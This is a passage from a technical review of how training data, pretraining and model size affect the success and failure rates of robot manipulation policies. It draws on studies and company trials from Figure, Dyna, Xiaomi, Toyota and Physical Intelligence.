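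Lowering the limit can therefore help more than any affordable amount of data. A 4 mm job is barely possible at the 3.85 mm limit without a wrist camera, but it is well above the 1.27 mm limit with more direct demonstrations. An engineer can use the formula to decide whether to collect more data or try to lower the limit. If failures rise steeply as the clearance tightens, a better camera or more direct demonstrations will probably help more than another thousand recordings.

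Xu and colleagues did only one training run for each combination of clearance and dataset size, and they reported the average of the three best scores during training, which overstates the policies' performance. They have not yet repeated the work on a physical robot, where friction, wear and imperfect sensors would probably raise the limit.

### The people and devices that record the data

Researchers can also keep the task and the number of demonstrations fixed and change who records them. Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, did this with public recordings of experienced and inexperienced operators performing simulated tasks. When the task was to place a square nut on a rod within 25 seconds, about 62 demonstrations from inexperienced operators were as useful as 40 from experienced ones.

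Most of that difference came from speed. Inexperienced operators worked slowly, and the policies trained on their demonstrations were slow too. When Guo and colleagues allowed 100 seconds, the ratio fell to 1.11. On another task, moving a can between bins, it fell only from 1.88 to 1.61, so slowness explained only part of the difference. Slowness would also matter on a production line whatever the time limit. Even with 100 seconds allowed, the policies trained by inexperienced operators achieved 26% fewer successes per unit of working time on the nut task.

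A dataset split evenly between the two groups also needed 13% more demonstrations than expected from the value of each group's demonstrations alone. With 100 demonstrations and a 100-second limit, the mixed policies succeeded 47% of the time, compared with 52% for policies trained only on the inexperienced group's demonstrations. Large companies employ many operators, so they may see a similar loss, although Guo and colleagues tested only four operators and success rates below 60%.

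Results on real robots are consistent with this. Shi and colleagues argue that varying the route to a goal helps a policy learn, while varying the speed along the same route only makes learning harder. They trained a small model to estimate the normal speed at each moment and adjusted the recordings to match. The average score rose from 0.46 to 0.53, the same gain as from using 2.5 times as much pretraining data. Their argument may also help explain why *RoboManipBaselines* (2025) found that success on simulated tasks often failed to rise steadily with more demonstrations and sometimes fell. That paper suggests that the more varied movements in larger datasets don't necessarily help learning.

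A small flaw shared by every recording can ruin a policy. In Cowling's demonstrations, the operator waited a median of 2.8 seconds before moving. Diffusion Policy, another common type of policy, learned to stay still and never started in 106 of 110 attempts. More data did little to help, and even with 200 demonstrations it failed to start in 18 of 20 attempts. After Cowling cut the idle seconds, which made up 17% of the data, it failed to start in only 15 of 150.

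The recording method also affects success. *FOMI* (2026) compares demonstrations recorded with a hand-held device to those recorded by steering the robot, on tasks that require careful contact. With 25, 50 and 100 hand-held demonstrations per task, average success was 42%, 59% and 78%. With 25 robot demonstrations, it was 70.5%. Hand-held recording was about twice as fast, so half an hour would produce either 50 hand-held demonstrations or 25 on the robot. The robot demonstrations therefore gave the better policy for the same recording time, but collecting them occupied a robot.

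More accurate hand-held devices may close this gap. *HiFi-UMI* (2026) used a device that tracks the hands to within about 3 mm. Across three models, policies post-trained only on the device's recordings came within 3.1 percentage points of policies post-trained on robot demonstrations. The datasets differed in size, and the experiment did not vary accuracy on its own, so it doesn't prove that accuracy was the reason. The best policy succeeded 85% of the time at a precise insertion task, still far below the reliability that most assembly work needs in production.

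### Model size and training method

More data helps only if the model can make use of it. A policy usually has one network that interprets camera images and another that produces movements. Lin and colleagues enlarged each network separately on the pouring task, keeping the data fixed. Scores rose from 0.66 with a small image network to 0.81 with a medium one and 0.90 with a large one. Enlarging the movement network gave no similar improvement, with scores of 0.88, 0.90 and 0.83. The hard part of the test was recognising unfamiliar bottles in unfamiliar rooms, so it makes sense that better vision helped more.

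The size of the movement network did matter in Xu and colleagues' ball-rolling task, where more data helped predictably only after they enlarged the network. Their policy received the ball's position directly instead of camera images, so better vision could not have helped. Sartor and Thompson found an average exponent of 0.246 for model size, slightly lower than for data, but this average came from only 34 curves.

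The training method can matter more than data or size. Cowling fine-tuned π0.5 in two ways on the same recordings. When training could adjust only 0.07% of the model's parameters, the robot succeeded in 4 of 110 attempts, with no improvement as data increased. When training could adjust about a sixth of them, it succeeded in 130 of 200. The more restricted method might have worked with different settings, since a learning rate ten times higher gave 5 successes in 10.

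The way a person specifies the target also affects performance. Wu and colleagues trained three versions of one policy on the same recordings of rubbish disposal among similar-looking objects. The version given a text instruction scored 48%, the one given a point marked on the target scored 72%, and the one given a box drawn around the target scored 90%. A separate detector draws the box, so part of the improvement came from having another program recognize the target.

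Engineers could choose between models and methods much more cheaply if they could rely on validation loss, the error in predicting recorded actions, instead of running a robot. When Lin and colleagues added both places and objects on the pouring task, loss and real scores were almost perfectly correlated. But when they compared training methods, the one with the lower loss had the worse real score. Adjusting only a small part of the image network gave a loss of 0.0049 and a real score of 0.72, while full training gave a loss of 0.0060 and a score of 0.90. A smooth decline in validation loss is therefore weak evidence that a robot will fail less often.

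## Pretraining on large collections of human and robot data

Companies that pretrain on large collections usually plot validation loss against hours of data, because loss is easy to measure. Some also fine-tune models pretrained on different amounts of data, then test them on real robots. Those tests are directly relevant to the failure rate, but each covers only a few tasks, and most success rates are well below 90%.

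### GEN-0's scaling law

Generalist trained GEN-0 on 270,000 hours of recordings from thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces. To measure the effect of data, the company pretrained copies of the model on subsets of different sizes, fine-tuned every copy on 16 sets of tasks, and measured how well each one predicted the movements in new recordings. Different people had recorded the fine-tuning data, in different places. The error fell on all 16 sets as the pretraining data grew, and Generalist fitted a law of this form:

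L(D) = (D_c/D)^α

L is the prediction error on a task after fine-tuning, D is the number of recorded movement sequences in the pretraining data, and D_c and α are fitted constants. This is the power law from the earlier sections, with prediction error in place of the failure rate. Generalist uses the law in talks with customers to estimate how much more data is needed to reach a given level of error. For a job that involves sorting, buttoning and hanging clothes, Generalist extends the curve to a billion sequences.

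The law sets no minimum error, so it implies that enough data would reduce the error to almost nothing. That cannot hold indefinitely, because two people hanging up the same shirt move differently and no model can predict every such difference. The announcement's text also omits the value of α, which a customer would need to work out how much more data the next improvement would take.

Generalist's 1-billion-parameter model stopped improving early in pretraining, while its 6- and 7-billion-parameter models kept improving, and the largest did best. Generalist compares the small model's plateau to ossification, a term from language-model research for a network that can no longer absorb new data. A company that had trained only the small model might have concluded that more data was useless. However, Generalist measured the plateau by prediction error on one withheld task, not by robot failures.

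The company also ran blind comparisons on real robots, and more pretraining again helped. The best results, which peaked at 99% in certain cases, came from combining the full pretraining dataset with more than 550 hours of task-specific data instead of 5.6 hours. One operator recording 40 hours a week would need about 14 weeks to collect 550 hours.

### Human video and hand-held grippers

NVIDIA tested whether video of people can replace most robot data. In *EgoScale*, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) pretrained a VLA on 20,854 hours of video, most of it from cameras that people wore while working in homes, shops and factories. Software estimated how the people's wrists and fingers moved and converted this into joint angles for a robot hand with 22 joints. They then fine-tuned the model on five delicate tasks, such as separating one card from a deck and moving liquid with a syringe, using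 100 robot demonstrations for each task except shirt rolling, which had 20.

They fitted a different kind of curve to the validation loss:

L = 0.024 − 0.003 ln(D)

Under this formula, each doubling of the data lowers the loss by about 0.002. Zheng and colleagues define D as hours of data, but the loss would then be negative above about 3,000 hours, which is impossible for a squared error. The constants make sense if D is in thousands of hours, with the loss falling from 0.024 at 1,000 hours to 0.015 at 20,000. The formula would still give a loss of zero at about 3 million hours, so the loss must start falling more slowly before then.

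On the real robot, average task completion rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of pretraining to 0.71 with 20,000. The scores include partial credit, and each policy had about 20 attempts per task, split between two training runs.

Zheng and colleagues' main result is that their final model improved average success by 54% over a model with no pretraining. They do not specify whether this gain is relative or in percentage points, but percentage points are much more likely. They also report that human video improved average task completion by over 55%. If that gain were relative, the model with no pretraining would have scored about 0.46, well above the 0.30 for a model pretrained on 1,000 hours of human video. A gain of 55 percentage points would put it at about 0.16, which is below 0.30, as expected for a model with no pretraining.

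Xiaomi Robotics (2026), in *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, pretrained a VLA on more than 100,000 hours of recordings collected with hand-held grippers, then trained it on about 10,000 hours of mostly robot data. To save computing, they ran their scaling tests with about 20,000 hours of pretraining data. The four test tasks, such as storing shoes and tidying a sofa, were in the training data, but the rooms and objects were new. Without any pretraining on movements, the robot succeeded 26% of the time. Pretraining on an eighth of the 20,000 hours raised this to 53%, half to 69% and all to 75%.

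Xiaomi also varied the size of the model, using all 20,000 hours each time. The success rate was 61% with 2.6 billion parameters, 75% with 5.1 billion and 79% with 10.5 billion. None of these models stopped improving as Generalist's smallest one did. With only 2,500 or 5,000 hours, however, the 5.1-billion-parameter model's validation error fell and then rose again, a sign that the model was memorising its training recordings. Zheng and colleagues saw the same with 1,000 and 2,000 hours. A curve can therefore flatten because either the model or the dataset is too small relative to the other.

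Dyna Robotics used the most data. In August, it announced that it had pretrained DYNA-2 on over a million hours of first-person human video and no robot data (Dyna Robotics, 2026). DYNA-2 is a world-action model, which learns to predict the next frames of a video and the next movements. According to gmagazine's summary of the company's technical report, Dyna pretrained models on 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 hours with the same mix of sources, then fine-tuned each on 14 tasks with at most ten hours of robot data per task. The average scores were 20%, 28%, 45% and 53%, respectively.

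Dyna's press release puts the gain at "20% to 80–90%" on high-precision manufacturing tasks. topicqueue's *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* points out that this range comes from a single task. The newsletter adds that Dyna designed, ran and scored its own robot tests and has not released the model. It also describes a smaller test by the Chinese company JD, in which scores kept rising as human video grew from about 5,300 to 53,000 hours.

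### How quickly robot failures fall

All three companies report that performance had not levelled off at the largest amount of data, though it may have been improving very slowly. For a rough comparison, suppose that the gap between each score and a perfect score follows a power law from the smallest dataset to the largest.

| Model | Pretraining hours | Average score | Exponent | Data multiplier for a tenfold smaller gap |
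|---|---|---|---|---|
| EgoScale | 1,000 to 20,000 | 0.30 to 0.71 | 0.29 | 2,500 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 2,500 to 20,000 | 53% to 75% | 0.30 | 2,000 |
| DYNA-2 | 1,000 to 1,000,000 | 20% to 53% | 0.08 | 10 trillion |

The first two exponents are close to 0.276, the average that Sartor and Thompson found in earlier robot research. At Xiaomi's rate of improvement, reaching 90% success on its four tasks would take about 400,000 hours of pretraining data, which the largest companies could obtain. Reaching 99% would take about 800 million hours.

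These figures are extrapolations from a few points, at success rates too low to show whether failure rates level off, and the three companies used different tasks and scoring. Each company also kept the later training data fixed, whereas a company that wanted a reliable robot would add demonstrations of the job. Individual tasks can also improve much faster than the average. Dyna's robot never turned the key of a lockbox with up to 100,000 hours of pretraining, but it succeeded 90% of the time with a million hours. Still, if the next tenfold increase shrank the average gap as much as the last one did, Dyna's next goal of 10 million hours of video would bring the average score to only about 60%.

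Elsewhere, Dyna reports that DYNA-2 and its predecessor, DYNA-1, both complete their tasks 99.9% of the time, but it does not give the number of attempts. It also reports a stricter measure, the share of results good enough for the customer. At a customer's site that neither model had trained on, this share was 87% for DYNA-2 and 46% for DYNA-1. A robot can evidently finish almost every task and still do about one in eight badly. Dyna says it matched the two models' training data, so the improvement is evidence for the new design rather than for more data.

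### The Toyota comparison

The TRI LBM Team (2025) at Toyota Research Institute tested its models more carefully than any of these companies did. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, the team pretrained policies on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, which included more than 500 of its own tasks and public robot data. It then fine-tuned them on individual tasks and compared them with policies of the same design trained from scratch on one task.

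The team ran 1,800 attempts on real robots. Evaluators did not know which policy they were watching, the order was random, and an image overlay helped them put the objects in the same places for every policy. Each policy had 50 attempts at each real task and usually 200 at each simulated one. Xiaomi's fine-tuning test had ten attempts per task.

Across all tasks combined, the pretrained policies did better in simulation and on real robots. The advantage was clearest when conditions differed from those in the training data. On 16 simulated tasks included in pretraining, the pretrained policy was significantly better on three under normal conditions and on ten under changed conditions.

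Pretraining helped most with learning new tasks. In simulation, a pretrained policy needed less than 30% of the task data to match one trained from scratch. When a real robot had to set a breakfast table, a pretrained policy given 15% of the demonstrations got further than a single-task policy given all of them, which never finished the task.

Without fine-tuning, the pretrained policy did not outperform the single-task policy in any of eight comparisons on real robots. It was worse in three and statistically indistinguishable in five. The team later found an error in how it had scaled the pretraining data, which may have contributed to these results. Pretraining could hurt performance even after fine-tuning. On a simulated task that involved turning a cup upside down, the fine-tuned policy succeeded only 33.5% of the time, substantially less than the policy trained from scratch, and the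 robot never moved in 89 of 200 attempts.

The team also varied the amount of pretraining data, using a quarter, half or all of its own tasks, and then all of them plus the public data. When it fine-tuned with 15% of the available demonstrations, every increase in pretraining data measurably raised task completion. The team suggests that less pretraining might be enough when task data is plentiful. These effects were detectable only in partial-credit scores, because the new tasks were hard and success rates were too low to separate the policies. The team had aimed for success rates near 50%, where differences between policies are easiest to detect. The study is therefore strong evidence that pretraining helps, but it was not designed to measure what happens at success rates above 99%.

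### Why prediction error and success can disagree

Zheng and colleagues report that validation loss closely tracks real-robot performance, and Generalist and Xiaomi also found that the two improve together. But in the mouse and bottle experiments by Lin and colleagues, the training method with the lower loss scored worse on real robots. These findings are compatible because the companies changed the amount of data, while Lin and colleagues changed the training method.

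In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) measured how accurately 82 models from his ball-and-basket experiment predicted the actions in 25 demonstrations that none of them had trained on. He then compared their errors with their success in 930 attempts on the real arm. For every type of policy, models trained on more demonstrations had lower error and succeeded more often. For ACT, the rank correlation between error and success was −0.88, where −1 would mean that lower error always went with higher success. But a simulation in which success depended only on the number of demonstrations gave nearly the same correlation, −0.89. Among models trained on the same demonstrations, error did not predict which would succeed more often.

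EgoScale compared five dataset sizes, and both loss and success improved as the data grew, so a close match between them was likely. A company that varies only the amount of data will see the same pattern even if loss contains no other information about success.

Across different types of policy, Cowling found that the relationship reversed. At 200 demonstrations, the rank correlation between error and success was +0.90, so policies with lower error generally did worse on the robot. The Diffusion Policy that hardly ever started moving had the lowest error and succeeded in 3 of 110 attempts. The reversal was partly because Cowling scored some policies on predictions further into the future, which are harder. But SmolVLA and π0.5 predicted equally far ahead and had almost equal errors at 200 demonstrations (4.98 and 5.11), and SmolVLA succeeded 38% of the time while π0.5 succeeded 73% of the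 time.

Nearly all of that difference came from attempts in which SmolVLA's arm never moved. When it did move, it succeeded 71% of the time, almost the same rate as π0.5. A test on recorded demonstrations cannot detect this failure, because people always move in demonstrations. Nor can it show whether a robot will recover from a mistake that no demonstrator made. Pretraining on more recordings might make such failures less common, but a lower validation loss would not be proof that it had.

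Success also depends on errors at a few critical moments, whereas loss averages errors over all moments, so the two can be only loosely connected. In DYNA-2's results, average prediction error on robot recordings fell by 29% between 10,000 and 100,000 hours of pretraining, but the robot still could not turn the lockbox key. Between 100,000 and a million hours, error fell by only 6%, but success with the key rose from 0% to 90%. Perhaps the later models became accurate enough to fit the key into the lock, which would barely affect an average over 39 other tasks.

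The same loss curve can imply very different amounts of data for raising a robot's success rate from 99% to 99.9%. Dyna found that prediction error on robot recordings fell as a power of the amount of training data, with an exponent of 0.0713. If a robot succeeds whenever its error at one critical moment stays within a fixed tolerance, and its errors follow a normal distribution, the improvement requires a 39% cut in squared error, or about 1,000 times as much data. If failures instead come from rare blunders that also make up most of the squared error, the failure rate falls only in proportion to the loss, and the same improvement requires about 100 trillion times as much data. If the blunders are too rare to affect the average, the loss can keep falling while the failure rate stays the same.

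The choice of error measure can change whether training or extra data appears to help. As Cowling trained Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA, their validation loss rose two- to fivefold, but the error in the movements they produced stayed level or fell, by up to 29%. This happened because their loss measures how well the network repairs deliberately corrupted movements, not how good its final output is. When Dyna added 50,000 hours of video without movement labels, prediction error fell from 0.340 to 0.120 on robot recordings but rose by 4% on human recordings, so checking only the human recordings would have made the extra video look useless.

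Generalist compared eight pretraining datasets using both prediction error and reverse KL divergence, which takes into account the whole range of movements a model might produce. On tasks drawn from real-world applications, the dataset with the highest prediction error had the lowest divergence. Generalist reports that a model with high prediction error and low reverse KL divergence tends to retain several ways of doing a task, which can help when it is later trained with reinforcement learning.

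### What pretraining saves

The best-supported benefit of pretraining is that a robot needs fewer demonstrations of each new job. Zheng and colleagues took this furthest. They pretrained a model on human video, then trained it on about 50 hours of human recordings and 4 hours of robot recordings from matching scenes. The model then learned to fold a shirt from one robot demonstration and 100 human ones, scoring 0.88 out of 1. Models without either of the two earlier stages failed.

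Xiaomi's fine-tuning test shows the same benefit on longer jobs. The company trained its model and π0.5 on four new tasks: packing a phone, loading laundry, refilling a printer and packing a box. With an average of nine hours of data per task, Xiaomi's model succeeded 75% of the time and π0.5 succeeded 40% of the time. With four times as much data, the rates rose to 85% and 53%. Xiaomi's model did better with 36 hours of data in total than π0.5 did with 144.

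The comparison may favour Xiaomi, which ran the test on its own robots and used a different fine-tuning method for each model. Xiaomi Robotics' project page, *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), reports that box packing reached 100% for both models with the larger dataset, while printer refilling fell from 70% to 60% for Xiaomi's model. With ten attempts per task, that drop is one extra failure, and ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true failure rate of 26%.

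Pretraining can greatly reduce the number of demonstrations a robot needs without cutting its failure rate tenfold, as going from 90% to 99% success requires. On the breakfast-table task, Toyota's pretrained policy did better with 15% of the data than a policy without pretraining did with all of it, so pretraining had at least the same effect as a 6.7-fold increase in demonstrations. If the failure rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of demonstrations (an exponent of 0.5), a 6.7-fold increase divides it by about 2.6, enough to raise success from 90% to 96%. Going from 90% to 99% would take a 100-fold increase.

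Pretraining might also raise the exponent, which would reduce the data needed for each further nine of reliability, but there is little evidence of this so far. In Cowling's experiment, the benefit of pretraining disappeared by 100 demonstrations, and the Toyota team also saw less need for pretraining when task data was plentiful. Generalist did get its highest success rates by combining the most pretraining with the most task data, but it has not published an exponent for the failure rate.

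Suppose a policy trained from scratch needs 1,000 demonstrations to reach 99% success on a task, and the exponent is 0.5 with or without pretraining. With the Toyota saving, a pretrained model would need 150. If the same saving held at higher success rates and the failure rate did not level off, the pretrained model would need 15,000 demonstrations instead of 100,000 to reach 99.9%, and 1.5 million to reach 99.99%.

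## Trials in unfamiliar homes and on unfamiliar tasks

Pretraining may also spare companies from collecting data in every new place a robot works. This would help most in homes, because they all differ and nobody can rearrange each one around a robot. On 17 September 2026, Figure published the results of a test in 30 rented homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Its humanoid robots tried to make beds, fold towels and put away toys, and completed 237 of 420 attempts (56%). A version of the same model without pretraining completed 35.

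### Figure's 30 homes

Figure trained Helix 2.5 from random parameters, pretraining it only on Index, the company's collection of videos of people doing everyday activities. Figure then fine-tuned it into three policies, one for each chore, using data from other places. "Zero-shot" in this trial therefore refers to the homes and objects, as PyTorchKR's Korean account, *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), points out.

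Figure set the test objects aside beforehand. An AI model checked that they did not appear in the training data for the chores, and a person reviewed its findings. Each policy stayed the same in all 30 homes. Before each attempt, staff scattered the toys, crumpled the towels or messed up the bedding. The evaluation was blind, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次「空手」进陌生人家* (2026), a Chinese news report.

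The robot had one minute for each toy, three minutes for each towel, and one minute for each pillow and each side of the duvet. It got no credit for a partly finished chore, so the whole attempt failed if one folded towel missed the basket. Any safety intervention also counted as a failure.

| Chore | Requirement | With pretraining | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beds | Pillows and duvet corners at the head of the bed, duvet flat | 94 of 140 (67%) | 16 of 140 (11%) |
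| Towels | Four towels folded and in the basket | 87 of 140 (62%) | 12 of 140 (9%) |
| Toys | All 13 to 15 toys in the basket | 56 of 140 (40%) | 7 of 140 (5%) |
| All | | 237 of 420 (56%) | 35 of 420 (8%) |

Figure's text gives 9% for the model without pretraining, but the counts in its chart work out to 8%. Both versions had the same design, training settings and task data, so the improvement came from Index. However, the comparison model had no pretraining of any kind, so the test doesn't show whether Index is better than the image-and-text pretraining that most VLAs, including Figure's previous model, Helix 02, start from.

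The strict scoring also magnifies the improvement. If the robot is equally likely to succeed with every toy and each attempt is independent, a robot that clears all 14 toys 40% of the time puts away each toy about 94% of the time. Without pretraining, the figure is 81%. Under these assumptions, pretraining cut failures per toy only about threefold, from 19% to 6%, although it raised the number of cleared rooms eightfold.

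爱范儿 reports that the robots succeeded at least once in every home. This is weak evidence of consistency because they made an average of 14 attempts per home. Even a robot with a 30% success rate would have about an 80% chance of succeeding at least once in each of the 30 homes.

Figure also reports a scaling law for transfer from people to humanoid robots. According to 腾讯科技, Figure pretrained four models on increasing amounts of Index data, with the largest getting eight times as much as the smallest. Each doubling of the data reduced the error in predicting the robot's next movement. Figure used the smaller models to predict the largest one's error, and was off by only 0.54% of the total change across the range. The curve is impressively regular, but it measures prediction error. Figure's success rates compare only no pretraining with Helix 2.5, so they cannot show whether success rises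 with each doubling or levels off.

Figure also compared Helix 2.5 with Helix 02 on the same chores. Helix 02 had learned from data that Figure collected in the place where it tested the robot. Helix 2.5 achieved a similar success rate in homes it had never seen, with half as much task data. That would make a home robot much cheaper to introduce. It also suggests that unfamiliar homes caused only some of Helix 2.5's failures, since Helix 02 apparently failed about as often in a familiar place. This is only a rough inference because the two models differ in other ways.

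Figure's chief executive, Adcock (2026), posted four hours of video from the homes. That averages 34 seconds for each of the 420 attempts, so the video cannot show them all in full at normal speed. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes a scene in which the robot misses a toy, then tries again from another angle. The robot took more than five minutes to fold four towels.

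### The dispute over generalisation

Two roboticists objected publicly within days, according to 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026). Tony Zhao, who runs a rival home-robot company, Sunday Robotics, replied that useful work requires both generalisation and reliability. The robots had failed 183 times. Nikolai Ensslen, who co-founded the motion-control company Synapticon and is now developing humanoids, praised Figure for publishing its success rates but said they prove that imitation learning doesn't generalise. He says a robot generalises only if it works every time in a new place.

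Ensslen's definition makes reliability part of generalisation, so a robot with a 56% success rate fails it automatically. Generalisation more commonly means that a skill carries over to cases outside the training data, and the trial is good evidence of that. The objects were new, and Figure did not adjust the policies to the homes. The model without pretraining did worse, so the training data for the three chores are not enough to explain the result.

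It is less clear how unfamiliar the chores were to the pretrained model. Figure says that none of the three made up more than 1.90% of the pretraining data. But people had uploaded more than 16 million videos to Index by the time Figure unveiled it in August. If Figure had used them all, 1.90% would be about 300,000 videos of one chore. Figure filters the videos before training, so the actual number is probably lower, but the model may still have been trained on many videos of people folding towels. The homes may also have been less varied than one might expect of 30 homes. They were all in one region, and 极客公园's reporter thought they looked like well-lit show homes.

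Zhao's objection is harder to answer. Sunday reports that its own robot folded 778 of 785 garments, or 99.1%. 极客公园 notes that the two companies' rates are not directly comparable, because each of Figure's attempts involved four towels. But Figure's 62% success rate for four towels implies about 89% for each towel, again assuming independence. The resulting failure rate of about 11% is roughly 13 times Sunday's, although Figure's robots were working in unfamiliar homes.

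### The distance to 99%

Helix 2.5 failed in 44% of attempts. Pretraining on Index had cut the failure rate only about twofold, from 92%. Reaching 99% success would require cutting failures another 44-fold, which would take about five more reductions of that size. Reaching 99.9% would require a 440-fold cut, or about eight such reductions.

The table below estimates how much more pretraining data this would require if failures followed a power law with no floor. An exponent of 0.3 is close to the rough estimates for EgoScale and Xiaomi, while 0.5 is more optimistic.

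| Target | Cut in failures | Data multiplier, exponent 0.5 | Data multiplier, exponent 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.4-fold | 19 | 140 |
| 99% | 44-fold | 1,900 | 290,000 |
| 99.9% | 440-fold | 190,000 | 630 million |

Figure plans to expand its data collection 100-fold. On these assumptions, 100 times the data would raise the average success rate to 96% with the higher exponent and 89% with the lower one. Either would be a very large improvement, and close to or above the 90% that Rivière and Denain think would open a large market for laundry and cleaning, but still short of 99%. More demonstrations of each chore, or practice at it, could raise the rate faster than more pretraining data alone.

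### New combinations of robot and task

Figure used familiar chores in unfamiliar places. Physical Intelligence has tested whether a model can combine skills in ways absent from its training data. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a VLA with about 5 billion parameters. During training, the model receives a short instruction such as "fold the shirt", along with instructions for each step, pictures of how the scene should look after the step, and labels for speed, quality and mistakes. When the robot is working, a second model generates the pictures, and the operator can request fast, high-quality work without mistakes.

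The labels let the company train on failures and clumsy attempts without teaching the robot to copy them. In tests described by The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, a model without quality labels got worse as the company added more recordings of lower average quality, while a model with the labels kept improving.

In one test, π0.7 folded T-shirts with two heavy industrial arms. Its training data included this robot doing other tasks and a smaller robot folding laundry, but never this robot folding laundry. π0.7 succeeded 80% of the time. Human operators using remote control to fold shirts with these arms for the first time succeeded 80.6% of the time. They had an average of 375 hours of remote-control experience, according to Physical Intelligence's announcement, *π0.7* (2026).

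This is strong evidence that a skill can move between robots. It doesn't show that the robot folds as well as a person, because the operators were controlling heavy arms with imprecise grippers. The operators also made more progress through the task on average, 90.9% compared with 85.6% for π0.7. If a success counts as full progress, the operators completed about half of the task in an average failed attempt, and π0.7 completed just over a quarter.

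Physical Intelligence also asked π0.7 to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task for which the company had collected no demonstrations. Given only that instruction, the robot made several false starts and did part of the job. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps. The company then used those spoken instructions to train a higher-level policy to give the steps, so the robot could do the task alone without new remote-control demonstrations.

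A researcher at the company says in BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can* that the success rate was 5% in an early version of the experiment, and that about half an hour spent improving the explanation given to the robot raised it to 95%. The robot was not retrained, so it could evidently make most of the necessary movements already and failed because the instructions did not prompt them. A low success rate on a new task can therefore understate what a model has learned. Better wording won't help with physical errors such as dropping a potato, though, and the remaining failures may be of that kind.

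The novelty of the task is also disputed. After a long search, the company found two training recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, along with some from a public dataset called DROID, and described them as quite different from its test. The Decoder found that a DROID clip shows an arm opening an air fryer's drawer and putting a bottle inside, which is very close to loading a sweet potato. The company says that generalisation means recombining familiar pieces, and that whether a skill is new or remixed makes no practical difference. That is a reasonable answer for a customer who wants a sweet potato cooked, but the result is a poor guide to how the robot would handle tasks with no close match in its training data.

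### Hard tasks with a few hours of data

In December 2025, Physical Intelligence tested its model on the Robot Olympics, a set of everyday challenges devised by the roboticist Benjie Holson. They included turning a sock inside out, unlocking a door with a key, making a peanut butter sandwich and washing a greasy pan. The company first fine-tuned the model on each task, mostly with less than nine hours of data. Average success was 52%, and average progress through the tasks was 72%, according to the company's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025).

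A model pretrained on images and text but not on robot data completed none of the tasks and made only 9% progress on average. Adding robot pretraining raised the completion rate to 52%. The company did not use reinforcement learning or otherwise try to maximize the success rate, so 52% is not an upper limit on what the robot could achieve.

Holson admits in Robots and Startups' *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain* that he was wrong to expect some of the tasks to need force sensors or hands with many fingers. The robots managed with cameras and simple grippers. Hardware did rule out two of the hardest challenges, and no amount of training data would have changed that. The gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve, and the robot could peel an orange only with a metal tool, which the rules did not allow.

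The tests also did not show how far the new skills generalize. Rivière and Denain point out that the robot turned its key the right way without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had learned those particular locks. They found no demonstration with other locks or doors.

### Which training data carries over

π0.5, the company's model of April 2025, gives some idea of where the ability to work in new homes comes from. Physical Intelligence tested it in homes that were absent from the training data, then removed parts of the data and tested it again. Without the recordings from stationary robots in many other homes, success with familiar kinds of object fell from 83% to 57%. With unfamiliar kinds, the share of attempts in which the robot followed the instruction fell from 94% to 33%. Data from other types of robot in other people's homes was still useful to this robot in a new one.

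Video of people can also help. Figure used it for pretraining, while Physical Intelligence has tried adding it later, during fine-tuning. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in VLAs* (2025), the company fine-tuned π0.5 on robot data mixed with video from cameras that people wore, treating the positions of their hands as robot movements. In one task, the robot recordings showed eggs going into cartons, but only the human videos showed how to sort them by colour. Across four such tasks, adding the human videos roughly doubled the average score.

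The company then repeated the experiment with models pretrained on less varied data and found that human video helped more as the robot pretraining data became more diverse. Without human video, the egg-sorting score stopped improving once pretraining included about 60% of the robot data, but with human video it kept rising. The robot data did not contain the sorting rule, but more of it made the robot better at learning the rule from human video.

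### Breadth and reliability

A robot's breadth is the range of places, objects and tasks it can handle, and its reliability is how often it succeeds at a particular job. A programmed welding arm is highly reliable but has almost no breadth. Helix 2.5 has considerable breadth, but its reliability is still low.

A robot's ability to work in unfamiliar homes and its reliability at a task can improve separately because they involve different failures. If unfamiliar surroundings ruin 30% of a robot's attempts, and ordinary slips, such as losing hold of a towel, ruin 20% of the rest, the robot succeeds 56% of the time. Data from enough homes might remove the first problem, but adding more homes would not raise the success rate above 80%. Practice in one home might remove the slips, but the robot would still succeed only 70% of the time in new homes.

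An average over many homes also doesn't show how the failures are distributed. A robot that succeeds 56% of the time in every home has the same average as one that succeeds 99% of the time in half the homes and 13% in the others. The second robot is already useful to half of its owners. The first might become useful if it could detect its failures and retry without having broken anything. If its attempts were independent, it would have a 99% chance of finishing within six. Retrying would help the second robot much less in the homes where it does badly if something about those homes causes it to fail each time.

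Broad pretraining improves reliability when the remaining failures come from unfamiliar situations. A packing robot handling its first crushed carton has much the same problem as a household robot handling an unfamiliar duvet, and broad pretraining might help with both. It would do little for a robot that fails because its gripper slips.

Customers also differ in how much breadth and reliability they need. A factory can keep its parts and lighting the same, so it can use a robot with little breadth if the robot hardly ever fails. Rivière and Denain argue that in homes, a robot's range matters more than its reliability at each task, because owners don't want to retrain it after buying new pans. Zhao's demand for both is more persuasive where mistakes can do damage, such as a kitchen full of glasses or a room with a small child.

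Physical Intelligence reports that a single general model, π0.7, matched the success rates of specialist models it had trained separately with reinforcement learning to fold laundry, make espresso and build boxes. But π0.7 had learned from recordings of those specialists, which had become reliable by practising each job.

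## Learning from practice and the first reports of 99%

Practice shows a robot the results of its own mistakes, which demonstrations rarely include. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) calculated how much harm those mistakes can do when a policy learns only by copying demonstrations.

### How small errors build up

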